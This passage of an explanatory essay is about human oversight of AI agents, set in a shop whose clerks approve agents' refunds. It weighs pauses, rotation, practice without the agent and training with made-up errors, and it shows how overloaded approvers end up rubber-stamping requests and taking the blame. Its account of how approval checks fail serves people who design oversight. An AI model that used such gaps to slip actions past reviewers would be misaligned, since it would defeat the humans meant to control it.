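**Deliberate pauses** include compulsory breaks and questions that people must answer before approving an action, such as "What evidence would change your mind?" Breaks can help only with fatigue, and the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment missed most dangerous commands even when fresh. Questions could do more because they make people think about the case, but at 20 seconds each, they would add ten minutes to a day with 30 prompts and more than an hour to a day with 200. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so the shop should expect complaints.

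**Rotation** moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with the agent and without it. It limits boredom, and a newcomer may question something that a colleague has stopped noticing. But every handover loses information. A clerk who takes over five agents mid-task doesn't know what each has promised or which oddities the last clerk already investigated. The shop should rotate people when a batch of work ends, and have the outgoing clerk write down any open doubts.

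**Practice without the agent** most directly addresses the cause that Bainbridge identified. A clerk could decide 20 complaints by hand each month, which takes two hours at six minutes each. Comparing the clerk's decisions with the agent's also gives the shop an independent check on the agent. The 20 should include some difficult cases, since easy ones don't maintain the judgment needed when the agent fails. This remedy works less well for someone who uses an agent to do work they never learned. A developer supervising code in an unfamiliar language, for example, needs instruction first.

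Training can teach people which errors to expect and how to notice when their attention is slipping. General warnings about past incidents probably won't be enough. Clerks would practice something closer to the skill they need if they searched for the error in real refunds that went wrong and were then told the answer. As the agent improves and makes fewer errors, made-up ones can give clerks the practice that real ones used to provide.

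The shop could test any of these by giving it to half the clerks and counting how many made-up errors each group catches. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70% in the share caught, it would need about 93 such errors in each group, which would take about 19 weeks at five a week per group. A large company could get an answer much sooner and share it with shops too small to run the test.

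Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Clerks who fear for their jobs might refuse every doubtful refund, which would raise their detection rate but deny some customers refunds they are owed. The shop should therefore also count wrongly refused refunds, and use the results to change the workload before it blames anyone.

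### Responsibility without time or authority

An overloaded supervisor can easily end up with the blame for an agent's mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

A shop manager might put one clerk in charge of ten agents and write in the company's policy that "a person approves every large refund." If each agent asks for approval every 12 minutes, the clerk gets 50 requests an hour, or one every 72 seconds. A careful check takes three minutes, so the clerk can properly check only 20 of them and has to approve the other 30 without a careful check or let them pile up. When the manager complains about the queue, the clerk approves requests faster and checks fewer of them properly.

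Then the agent refunds a $4,000 wholesale order to a customer who never returned the goods. The log shows the clerk's name, the time and the word "approved," but not the 49 other requests that hour, the complaint missing from the approval screen, or the clerk's lack of permission to pause the agents. Anyone who investigates by reading the log will conclude that the clerk was careless. The shop may replace the clerk, but the new one will still have only about 72 seconds for each request.

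Mitchell and colleagues observe that the industry uses guidelines and product messages to tell users to review, audit and double-check an agent's work, but its products give them almost no means of doing this well. Users are also using the agent to finish a job, so they benefit from approving its work quickly, even though they are responsible for bad approvals.

Their suggestions on roles would help here. Whoever approves an action should understand the work and shouldn't gain from the approval, and the employer should drop targets that reward volume. A small shop could assign refund approvals to a clerk whose bonus doesn't depend on how quickly complaints close.

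The most important decision is how many agents to run, and the manager makes it, not the clerk. The manager should write down how many requests the agents are likely to send, how long a careful check takes, and who will have time to do the checks. The clerk needs the right to pause an agent and to refuse responsibility for another one. The log should record what the approval screen showed and how many requests were waiting. If the shop has time for only 20 careful checks an hour, it should run fewer agents or let them send fewer requests. A manager who runs ten anyway should answer for the refunds that nobody had time to check.
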